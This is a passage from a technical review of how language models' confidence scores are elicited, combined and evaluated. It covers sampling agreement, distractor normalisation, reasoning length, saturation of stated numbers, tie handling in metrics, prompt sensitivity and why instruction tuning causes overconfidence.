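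Much of the gain comes from using stated confidence to break ties. With two samples, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so many answers tie. Suppose two samples agree and state 90% and 80% confidence. The combined score is (1 + 0.85)/2, or 0.925. If they disagree and the chosen answer has a stated confidence of 95%, the score is (0.5 + 0.95)/2, or 0.725. A disputed answer can outrank an agreed one only if its stated confidence is more than 50 percentage points higher, which is rare when most stated confidences are between 80% and 100%. In practice, the combined score ranks agreed answers above disputed ones and uses stated confidence to order the answers within each group.

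This also explains why the weights hardly matter. Let λ be the weight on agreement and 1 − λ the weight on stated confidence. With two samples, a disputed answer outranks an agreed one only if its stated confidence is higher by more than

$$\frac{\lambda}{2(1-\lambda)}$$

If all stated numbers lie between 0.8 and 1, they differ by at most 0.2, and every weight λ above 0.29 gives the same ranking. Del and colleagues found nearly constant AUROC over a wide range of weights, so a developer doesn't need graded questions to tune the weight. The combined score isn't a probability, though, and needs rescaling before anyone reads 0.725 as a 72.5% chance of being right.

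The two scores also provide different information. Del and colleagues found that the scores' rankings differed most in mathematics and with few samples, which is where combining the scores helped most. As the number of samples grew, the rankings became more similar and combining the scores helped less.

A second sample was a better use of the same money than a separate judging pass. Del and colleagues tried three prompts that asked for confidence along with the answer and three that had the model judge the finished reasoning in a second pass, with up to 60,000 tokens for the judgement. On a subset of the tasks, AUROC for the best judging prompt was 0.006 higher than for the best same-reply prompt in mathematics and 0.004 higher in humanities, but 0.008 lower in STEM. The judging prompt that asked the model to look for hedging language did worst of the six in every field. Adding a second sample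 and combining the scores had raised AUROC by 0.064 to 0.129.

### Using confidence to choose among samples

Some developers already draw several samples because the most common answer is more often right than a single one. For them agreement costs nothing extra, and a confidence score can reduce the number of samples they need. Taubenfeld and colleagues weight each vote by the model's confidence in that sample:

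$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

where cᵢ is the confidence in sample i and T controls how much confidence counts. A very large T gives an ordinary majority vote, and a T near zero picks the single most confident sample.

If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, an ordinary majority vote needs about 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. Fewer than ten would be enough if right answers received twice the weight of wrong ones.

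Real scores separate right answers from wrong ones less cleanly, but weighting by them still greatly reduced the number of samples needed. Across nine instruction-tuned models and four reasoning benchmarks, ten samples weighted by P(True) were on average as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones. Ten samples weighted by a stated number from 0 to 100 were only as accurate as 14.4. Scoring an answer added little computation relative to generating it, since each answer with its reasoning typically ran to hundreds of tokens.

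AUROC across questions doesn't predict how well a score will choose among sampled answers to the same question. A score that gives 95% to every answer to an easy question and 5% to every answer to a hard one separates right from wrong very well overall, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question. When Taubenfeld and colleagues compared one right and one wrong answer to the same question, P(True) was higher for the right answer in 62% of pairs, and stated confidence was higher for it in 56%. Developers who want to choose among samples should test the score on pairs like these.

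### Asking about rival answers

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) combine agreement with a different kind of self-evaluation, in a method called DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence). They start from the observation that merely showing a model a claim can make it more confident in that claim. For example, a model that knows nothing about an actor might report 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so a total above 100% is a sign that the numbers are inflated.

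DINCO uses this sign in four steps:

1. Generate an answer and several rival answers, which the paper calls distractors.
2. Ask for the model's confidence in each one separately.
3. Divide the confidence in the original answer by the total.
4. Average the result with the agreement among a few samples.

The third step follows the formula

$$\text{normalised confidence} = \frac{f_0}{\max\left(1,\; f_0 + \sum_j w_j f_j\right)}$$

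where f₀ is the confidence in the answer, the other f's are the confidences in the rivals, and each w is a weight. The weight is low if a rival repeats another one or doesn't contradict the answer. A small model that judges entailment sets the weights, at less than 1% of the total computation.

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to its answer and 0.6 and 0.5 to two distinct alternatives. The total is 2.0, so the normalised confidence is 0.9/2.0, or 0.45. If 80% of the samples match the answer, the final score is (0.45 + 0.8)/2, or 0.625. When the total is below 1, the formula doesn't change the original confidence, because the list of alternatives may not include the correct answer.

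Each rival answer needs its own question. The prompt that Tian and colleagues used to get several guesses puts all the candidates in one reply, where the model can simply make its confidence numbers add up to 100%. Separate questions show whether the model would have accepted the rivals too. In a test of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, the total confidence over ten candidates tended to be higher when the model's answer was wrong.

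The table compares DINCO with other scores on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. P(True) and the full version of DINCO use token probabilities. The text-only version prompts the model to list rival answers and write its confidence as a number.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA: AUROC |
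|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.149 | 0.819 | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| Agreement, ten samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |
| DINCO, text only | – | – | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

DINCO was better calibrated than agreement for all three models. But without token probabilities, it ranked answers less well than agreement did, and much less well for GPT-4.1. Users who receive only text would therefore get better-calibrated confidence scores but have more trouble finding the errors. Users with token probabilities could instead use the probability of the answer, which requires no extra calls and ranked the SimpleQA answers about as well as DINCO.

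The paper's best-known claim is that DINCO with ten calls outperforms agreement among 100 samples, but that comparison covers only Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. The ten calls are five samples and five rivals. Because the model also has to rate the candidates, DINCO takes 32% more computation than ten-sample agreement, but 100-sample agreement takes 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO.

It makes sense that 100 samples would add little, since they only make the agreement score more precise. Rating the rival answers adds information that sampling can't supply. With ten candidates for each question, Qwen3-8B's most likely answer was also its highest-rated in only 592 of 1,000 cases.

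*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 24 text-only methods on four models and four dataset settings. No method was best in every condition, but those that combine several kinds of evidence did well in most.

### Does reasoning improve the stated number?

A reasoning model's long chain of thought takes a lot of compute, but it may also make the model's stated confidence more informative. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same underlying models on six sets of questions. The reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical results in the published tables, so six of the comparisons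 may contain a copying error, but the pattern is still clear among the other models.

Greater accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right, compared with 64% for its instruction-tuned counterpart. GLM-Z1 still had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Both kinds of model reasoned step by step before stating their confidence, so the way they reasoned must matter. Reasoning models try alternatives, check their work and backtrack. This difference could explain why ordinary step-by-step prompts in 2023 did not reliably help models rank their answers. Yoon and colleagues tested this explanation by editing the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TriviaQA and asking for a new answer and confidence.

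| Reasoning shown to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part that assesses confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking did the most damage. Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but improved its ranking, because it then mostly stated either 95% for answers that were usually right or 65% for answers that were usually wrong. Instruction-tuned models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this exploratory reasoning. GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

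In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how much a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 reasoned on 270 questions. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.56 without reasoning, 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning, and 0.88 with longer reasoning. They also compared reasoning with semantic entropy from ten short answers, which uses about as many tokens as one answer with 200 tokens of reasoning.

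| Method | Facts: accuracy | Facts: AUROC | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers without reasoning | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

With the same number of tokens, sampling ranked the answers better than reasoning did. But reasoning more than doubled the number of right answers in mathematics, which most users would value more than a better ranking of mostly wrong answers. On factual questions, reasoning barely changed accuracy, so its main benefit was a higher AUROC.

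### When more reasoning makes confidence worse

In these experiments, models were better calibrated with some reasoning than with none. But when Yoon and colleagues forced their models to continue by adding the word "Wait" at the end of the reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve further.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that the effect of extra reasoning on calibration depended on whether it produced more right answers. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, where extra reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more.

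On questions that the models got wrong at every effort level, high effort raised ECE by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, so their confidence in these wrong answers increased. Ranking can still improve if confidence in right answers rises even more, which is consistent with the AUROC gains that Podolak and Verma found.

Mei and colleagues also had a fresh copy of each model read the reasoning, look for flaws and state a new confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident. A separate pass may therefore correct some models' stated confidence, even though it hardly improved ranking in Del and colleagues' tests. Rescaling would make the same correction with less computation for anyone who has graded questions.

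Two other papers report that longer reasoning causes overconfidence, but they provide less evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) asked models to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in official reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash increasingly overestimated the scientists' confidence as its reasoning budget grew. A model could do badly at this task and still accurately estimate which of its own guesses were likely to be right.

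*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) used 47 trick questions and had results at several reasoning budgets for only one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy, the opposite of what the paper's theory predicts for long reasoning. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every budget. That contradicts these ECE values, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy.

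### Matching the method to the budget

When there is no room for extra tokens, the probability of the answer is the natural choice if the service provides it and the model answers directly. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared this probability with a stated confidence number on multiple-choice questions, using four models that did not reason first. AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for the probability of the chosen option and from 0.51 to 0.68 for the stated number. If the service returns only text, asking for a number in the same reply adds the fewest tokens, and that number is a better estimate when the model reasons first.

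A user with a few hundred tokens to spare can use them for reasoning or for sampling several answers. Reasoning is the better choice for calculations and multi-step problems because it also improves the answer. For short factual questions, ten direct answers take only about as much compute as 200 tokens of reasoning, and in Podolak and Verma's test they were slightly better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues' results with ten samples, and Voss's with five on questions about tables, also favoured sampling for most models that answered without long reasoning.

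When each answer takes thousands of tokens of reasoning, the best use of extra computation is usually to draw a second sample and have the model state a confidence number in both replies. Returns fall quickly after that. Going from two samples to eight raised the combined AUROC by 0.042 in mathematics and by about 0.02 in the other fields. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced agreement as a way to choose answers, named computation as a limitation and suggested starting with five or ten samples. For confidence estimates from reasoning models, starting with two is more efficient.

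Before the reasoning begins, a system can also ask the model how likely it is to answer correctly. If the forecast is low, the system can save tokens by sending the question to a stronger model or a person before the first model writes 5,000 tokens. The kind of forecast that Finlay and colleagues describe can't replace a check of the finished answer.

*SeSE* (2025) argues that sampling should always be worthwhile in safety-critical tasks because an undetected error costs more than the samples. But the value of extra samples depends on how many errors they catch that a cheaper score would miss. At $10 per million written tokens, a second reasoned sample costs about 5 cents and eight more cost 41 cents. Suppose the second sample catches two additional errors per hundred questions and the next eight catch one more. The second sample then pays for itself if a missed error costs more than $2.55,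 but the next eight do only if it costs more than $40.80.

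## How far the score depends on wording and format

Counting the errors a score catches only makes sense if the score means the same thing each time. Stated confidence may not, because models use so few different numbers that many answers tie, and a small change in the request can alter the number.

### Saturation

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews from the SST-2 benchmark as positive or negative and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98) and gave 95 for more than half of the reviews. This crowding of stated confidence into a few high values is called saturation.

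When a model states only a few different confidence values, the user has few places to set a threshold. Rejecting the least confident 24% of Qwen3-32B's answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next possible threshold rejected 40% and raised accuracy to 98.7%. A company that needs 98% accuracy would have to send an extra 16% of the reviews to people because the model used no confidence value in between.

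Newer models also give the same few confidence values repeatedly. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. High accuracy doesn't explain this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers and only 79% of those were right. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that five values still made up about 90% of replies when they turned on the reasoning modes of Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

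### How ties can reverse a comparison

Saturation also affects how researchers compare methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is much like Tian and colleagues' AUC but plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1, where the system rejects every answer.

A score with few values gives only a few points on this curve, and the researcher has to decide how to connect them. Take the two models from the worked example at the start, which both got seven of ten answers right. Model A stated 90% every time, so its curve has two points: an accuracy of 0.7 with nothing rejected and 1 with everything rejected. A straight line between them gives an area of 0.85. The line implies that A could reject half its answers and be 85% accurate on the rest, but A's score only allows keeping all of them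 or none. If the curve is instead drawn as a step, staying flat until the next real threshold, the area is 0.70. For Model B, which used two values, the areas are 0.88 with straight lines and 0.81 with steps. Straight lines therefore make A's score look almost as good as B's, even though A's can't help decide which answers to reject.

The same choice reversed the order of real methods. The table shows the average area for Qwen3-32B over four classification tasks.

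| Method | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Two guesses with a probability each | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence, average of four replies | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement fell from first place to last, as it also did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the four methods available through the service. The area for the label's probability didn't change, because those probabilities are hardly ever tied.

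In the straight-line column, a method that gave every answer the same confidence would have beaten all five methods in the table. Randomly ordered answers had an area of 0.652, which is roughly the model's average accuracy, so the constant-confidence method would have scored about (1 + 0.65)/2, or 0.83. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the published code of several earlier studies used straight lines.

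The steps in agreement's scores don't fully explain its last place, since its AUROC, which gives ties half credit, was also the lowest of the five at 0.573. But the test was hard for agreement, because four samples allow at most four values and a model picking from a short list of labels will often pick the same one each time. The result is weak evidence about how agreement performs with ten samples on open questions, where it did much better in Farquhar and colleagues' tests.

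Steps suit a system with a fixed threshold. A company with enough staff to check exactly 30% of its answers could instead choose at random among tied ones. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, gives the expected error rate for that case:

$$\text{expected error rate} = \frac{a + j\,b/g}{t + j}$$

Here the system has accepted t answers with a errors, and it accepts j more at random from a tied group of g answers with b errors. If Model B's user keeps all seven answers at 90% confidence (one error) and one of the three at 40% (two errors), the expected error rate is (1 + 2/3)/8, or 21%. With random tie-breaking, Model A's expected accuracy stays at 70% however many answers are rejected, so its ties don't improve its score.

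When ranking answers by stated confidence, leaving ties in the order of the data file is a mistake, because the file may list all the easy cases first. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) had stated confidences with only four values, so it broke ties at random 200 times and averaged the results.

### Changing the scale

Asking for a more precise number to counter saturation makes the ranking worse, because the extra digits are noise. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, asked for three decimals in six combinations of model and dataset, and the ranking got worse in all six. On biomedical yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o-mini's ranking measure fell from 0.936 to 0.580, no better than chance.

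A scale coarser than 0–100 may help slightly. Dai and Wang compared scales from 0–5 to 0–100, and 0–20 did best for all seven models in that test. They used a measure from psychology called metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the model does the task. A value of 1 means that confidence loses no information. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised metacognitive efficiency from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick.

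Changing the scale could move many replies across the line between high and low confidence without making them more informative, because the calculation draws that line at 90% or 95%, where the replies cluster. Merdjanovska and colleagues found almost no difference between the 0–9 and 0–100 scales, with areas under the curve of 0.716 and 0.713 for Qwen3-32B.

Unusual scales made the results worse. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 60 to 100, the models kept answering near the top, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's efficiency fell from 0.74 to 0.58. On a scale from 3 to 38, 18% of Gemini's replies fell well outside the range. The models seem to favour certain round numbers whatever the scale, which suggests that the stated number partly reflects habit.

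### Weighting the possible numbers

Users who can read token probabilities have a better remedy. When a model writes 90, it has also given some probability to other numbers. Instead of taking the number it happened to write, a program can average all of them, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{weighted confidence} = \sum_{v} v \cdot P(v)$$

If the model gives probability 0.5 to writing 90, 0.3 to 80 and 0.2 to 60, the weighted average is 45 + 24 + 12 = 81. If it gives 0.9 to 90 and 0.1 to 80 on another question, the average is 89. The model would most likely write 90 for both questions, so the written scores would tie even though the weighted averages differ.

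Many models write a number one digit at a time, so Merdjanovska and colleagues average each digit separately:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{first digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{second digit} = d)$$

This is an approximation because the service reports the second digit's probabilities only for the first digit the model wrote. If a model is equally likely to write 95 and 80, the exact average is 87.5, but the program would get 90 if the model wrote the 9 and 85 if it wrote the 8. The program also has to treat 100 separately because 100 begins with the same digit as 10. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoided the approximation by using prompts that let them read the probability of every percentage from 0% to 100%.

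Weighting the digits raised the area under Qwen3-32B's accuracy-rejection curve from 0.713 to 0.736 without extra inference compute. Averaging four stated numbers worked about as well but used four times as many tokens. On the film reviews, weighting increased the number of distinct values from 8 to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28% of the answers instead of 40%.

Weighting helps mostly by allowing finer thresholds. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE stayed at about 0.23, so weighting did not reduce overconfidence. Some of the 2.3-point gain may not reflect better information, because breaking ties at random also raises the area when the curve has steps. Adding a little random noise to the plain stated numbers would show how much of the gain comes from breaking ties. People who receive only text are the main users of stated confidence, and they can't use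 this method.

### Where researchers read the token probability

The probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much this affects the comparison between stated confidence and token probability. Five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, using Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a guess and a probability in one reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answers, stated probabilities and correctness grades fixed, and changed only the prompt they used when computing the probability of the answer's tokens. They averaged this probability over the tokens to remove the effect of length.

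| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question; the reply starts with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess; the reply starts with "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt; the reply starts with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 throughout. A researcher would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers much better than token probability after using the plain question, but would conclude the opposite after using the original prompt. The method with the higher AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, counting only clear results.

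Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. A likely reason is that a chat model usually answers a plain question with a full sentence, so a bare "Paris" gets a low probability even if the model is sure of the fact. Asking for a probability as well made little difference to the ranking.

Calibration also changed, but not in a consistent direction. Token scores were usually too low with the plain question and always too high with the original prompt. The original prompt therefore tended to give better calibration when a model got most answers right, but never when it got most of them wrong.

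The score also depends on which answer's probability is measured. Some evaluations use the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer. In Kim and Kang's test, this raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783 under the original prompt, but no real system could use such a score because it requires knowing the right answer.

Stated confidence depends on how an answer is worded as well as on who appears to have written it. Kim and Kang supplied answers to trivia questions and let the model write only the probability. The model rated the standard form of a correct answer 11 points higher than another accepted form, about twice the 6-point gap between a right answer and another model's plausible wrong one.

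Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same dependence on the prompt. This dependence was much weaker for multiple-choice questions, where the winner by AUROC never changed. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

### Whether different requests measure the same thing

The standard prompts in "Asking the model to state its confidence" are all meant to elicit the probability that an answer is right. If they do, answers that score high with one prompt should score high with the others. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested this with three requests: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass earned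 0.

The standard set before the experiment was a rank correlation of at least 0.60. The measured correlations were 0.13 between number and label, −0.07 between number and choice, and 0.25 between label and choice. Under the scoring rule, a model should answer whenever its confidence is above two thirds, but the models declined to answer in 27% of the replies that stated a confidence of 90 or more.

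These results are weak evidence about current systems. All five models were from the Qwen2.5 family and had at most 7 billion parameters. Of the 15,000 stated numbers, 87% were 90 or higher, and a score that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. The three requests also differed in more than wording, since a decision to pass may depend on how a model handles penalties.

Stronger models answered two similar requests much more consistently. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a number between 0 and 1 in two slightly different ways, on 100 questions, and the numbers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looked for the parts of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, that contribute most to inflated confidence, and found that six to eight of the top ten stayed the same under three rewordings of the request. Models seem to use partly the same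 process to answer reworded requests, and they may use other processes when asked for a label or a decision.

Confidence scores from two differently worded requests can correlate highly and still lead to different decisions. Meyer and colleagues took DeepSeek Flash's and Claude Sonnet 5's answers to 99 trivia questions and asked again for confidence in each answer, once in other words and once as the probability of being wrong. The scores changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. For DeepSeek, the rewording raised AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944. For Sonnet, the two new requests lowered it from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. The threshold crossings are a direct count, but the AUROC differences could be chance because each model made so few errors.

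A score can also be too stable. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on 11 models. They reworded the instruction for answering the question and kept only the cases where the answer's meaning stayed the same. Stated confidence barely changed, with a robustness (1 minus the average standard deviation across wordings) of 0.986. When they reworded the request for confidence itself, including its scale, robustness fell to 0.913, which means the average standard deviation rose from about 1 percentage point to about 9.

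They then sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether confidence changed when the answer did. On a scale from 0 to 1, their measure of this was 0.03 to 0.08 for stated confidence and 0.18 to 0.28 for P(True), depending on the dataset. The steadiness of stated confidence is therefore partly a fault, since a model that always says 95% is unaffected by rewording but also gives 95% to two answers that contradict each other.

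Ordinary measures can fail to show that a score ignores the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a score based only on how hard each question is, and it had almost perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83. Taubenfeld and colleagues' test on pairs of answers to the same question would expose the problem.

### One prompt, tested on one's own questions

People who use stated confidence can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that a working system needs only one prompt. If the developer fixes the wording, the model and the kind of question, the numbers only need to rank that system's answers well, even if another wording would give different numbers. Xia and colleagues accept this point and consider the traditional measures sufficient where prompts are fixed and answers vary little.

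Stated confidence often still ranks right answers above wrong ones when most replies use the same few values. In Dai and Wang's tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, although three values covered most replies. Meyer and colleagues' AUROCs stayed above 0.90 under all three requests. Results on classification are lower, at 0.66 for Qwen3-32B and 0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a developer needs to test a prompt before relying on it.

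Sun and colleagues argue that stated confidence has a poor reputation partly because of how it is measured. Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, they report that a single stated number ranks cases surprisingly well. However, their ranking measure appears to be inflated for coarse scores. GPT-5-nano stated the same confidence for every biomedical question and still scored 0.81, which is the value that straight-line interpolation gives a constant score when 62% of the correct answers are "yes".

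Their other finding, that stated confidence offered a median of only six possible thresholds, is better supported. A developer who has token probabilities can use them as weights to get more thresholds, but one who sees only text has to accept these few or pay for more calls to the model.

Developers should keep the prompt fixed. If the wording, the language or the model version does change, they should repeat the test on graded questions before trusting the old threshold. Anyone who tries several prompts and keeps the best should measure it again on new questions, because part of its lead over the others is due to luck.

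### What a sound comparison holds fixed

Comparing two kinds of score takes more care than testing one. Kim and Kang end with a list of what researchers should report, and the evidence on ties adds to it. A comparison is fair only if:

1. All scores describe the same answers, marked by the same rule. Requiring an exact match with the answer key instead of accepting a close one moved the calibration gap between stated confidence and token probability by 0.18 when Kim and Kang used the plain question.
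2. The token probability belongs to the exact string that the model wrote, and the researcher reads it under the prompt that the real system will use.
3. The report gives the full text of every prompt, including the confidence scale, and says how it combines the probabilities of several tokens.
4. Tied answers get the same treatment for every method, either as steps or as an average over random orders.
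5. The results include a measure of ranking next to ECE. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, rescaled stated confidence had about half the ECE of agreement (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed close to the average accuracy, but agreement had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).
6. The difference between the methods comes with an interval, calculated by resampling the same questions for both. Of the 13 combinations in which Kim and Kang's winner by AUROC seemed to change with the prompt, five were too close to call.

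## Why instruction-tuned models overstate their confidence

Even when the prompt and grading stay the same, instruction-tuned models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, most stated confidence levels fell between 80% and 100%. Researchers have proposed several causes. Models may imitate the way people write about confidence. Reinforcement learning may concentrate probability on favoured answers, and the reward models used in it may give higher scores to replies that sound sure. A model may also rate an answer higher because it is presented as the model's own, or its rating may depend little on the answer. The tests that developers use to compare models also reward guessing.

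Some of these explanations concern token probabilities, and others concern the confidence number the model writes. A cause of overconfidence in one may not affect the other.

### How much of the error tuning adds

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured both scores on MMLU for a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They tested each base model and its instruction-tuned version with the same plain prompt, then tested the tuned version again with its chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant messages. The table shows the average ECE over the six pairs.

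| | Probability of each option | P(True) | Stated number | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, chat template | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |

Tuning raised the calibration error of the option probabilities by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and by another 1.1 with the template. The increase in error varied widely between models. With tuning and the template together, the larger Llama's error rose from 0.057 to 0.109, while the smaller Gemma's rose from 0.062 to 0.421. Tuning therefore doesn't have to ruin calibration, and how a developer does it probably matters a great deal.

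For the other three columns, the models rated all four options of every question separately. Three of the four are always wrong, so the correct average confidence is 25%, and a model that stated 100% every time would have an ECE of 0.75. The errors in these columns are therefore larger than a user would see for the answers a model chooses.

The base models were also badly calibrated when they had to give a number, with an error of 0.393, although their P(True) for the same options had an error of only 0.096. They could judge the options fairly well but couldn't express that judgement as a percentage. About two thirds of the tuned models' error in stated numbers was present before tuning, compared with just over a quarter of their error in option probabilities.

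### Imitation of how people write

The poor confidence estimates from base models fit the idea that models copy human habits. If people mostly write down a percentage when they feel fairly sure, a model trained to predict text will learn that high numbers usually follow the word "confidence", regardless of the answer. Xiong and colleagues suspected something like this because the numbers in their tests were mostly multiples of five.

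The evidence is only indirect. A base model may also do badly because its training data contains few examples of people expressing a judgement as a percentage.

The method used by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provides some evidence that overconfidence is more than a habit of writing high percentages. They compared the probability of each percentage with its probability in a neutral prompt that left out the question, and used the percentage that gained most instead of letting the model write freely. This correction should remove much of a general preference for writing 90 or 95, yet the base models' numbers were still far too high. A direct test would change how often high percentages appear in the training text and check whether the model's stated confidence changes too.

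### Training that concentrates probability

The large increase in the error of the option probabilities has a better-supported explanation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions. Tuning consistently raised the models' confidence in their answers but changed accuracy little, so calibration got worse. The reasons a model gave for its answers also varied less from sample to sample, even after the researchers controlled for the answer chosen and the length of the reasons.

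The mathematics of preference training shows how this can happen. During preference training, a model learns to write replies that people, or a reward model trained on people's choices, rate highly. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the version it started as. For one common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, write the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new and old probabilities. Rearranging gives

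$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old model gives 60% to one answer and 40% to another, the first earns 1 point more reward, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight then grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises to 92%. The reward may have been for a friendlier tone, so the answer is no more likely to be right than before.

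Training that rewards only right answers has the same effect. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that chooses between them in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of giving the first answer towards 100%. This improves accuracy, but the probability no longer matches how often the answer is right.

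### The temperature test

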